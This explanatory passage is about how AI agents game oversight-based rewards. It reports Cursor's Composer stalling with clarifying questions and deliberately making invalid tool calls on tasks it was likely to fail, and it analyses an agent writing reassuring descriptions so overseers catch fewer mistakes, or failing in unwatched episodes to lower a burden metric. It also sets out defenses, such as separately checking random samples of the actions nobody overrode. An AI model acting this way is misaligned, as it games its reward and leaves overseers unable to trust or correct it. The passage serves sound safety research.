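Cursor encountered a similar problem in a deployed product. Part of its Composer model's reward came from the edits it made, and Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Some of those questions were presumably useful, but Jackson and colleagues report that the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if the reward hadn't been changed. Cursor had also been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make invalid calls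 deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures.

An agent could also reduce overrides by making its mistakes harder to notice. If the agent in the same example stopped making mistakes, the ideal overseer's overrides would fall only from 42 to about 36. If it made as many mistakes as before but wrote such reassuring descriptions that the overseer became half as likely to stop anything, overrides would fall to 21. A reward for few overrides would therefore favour writing reassuring descriptions over eliminating mistakes.

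Measures that allow for limited attention can have the same weakness. Zavattari and colleagues score an agent by the burden it places on its overseer:

burden = (episodes watched + 2 × interventions) / all episodes

Failures in episodes that nobody watches don't add to the overseer's burden. Suppose an overseer watches 50 of 100 episodes and intervenes in ten, for a burden of 0.7. If those ten failures had occurred in unwatched episodes instead, the burden would be 0.5, even though the agent had performed no better. The researchers therefore also report how many failures an overseer would find by watching every episode.

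An agent can instead be designed to learn nothing from interruptions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe work by Orseau and Armstrong showing that, under certain conditions, some learning methods arrive at the same behaviour they would have learned without interruptions. This removes the agent's incentive to avoid interruptions, but it also stops the agent from learning what the overseer knew.

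A company that wants an agent to learn from overrides could reward it for results that someone checks separately, including a random sample of the actions nobody overrode. A mistake would then count against the agent whether or not the overseer caught it, and a needless stop would not. For judgement calls, the company could record the preference and who holds it without marking the agent's choice as a failure.
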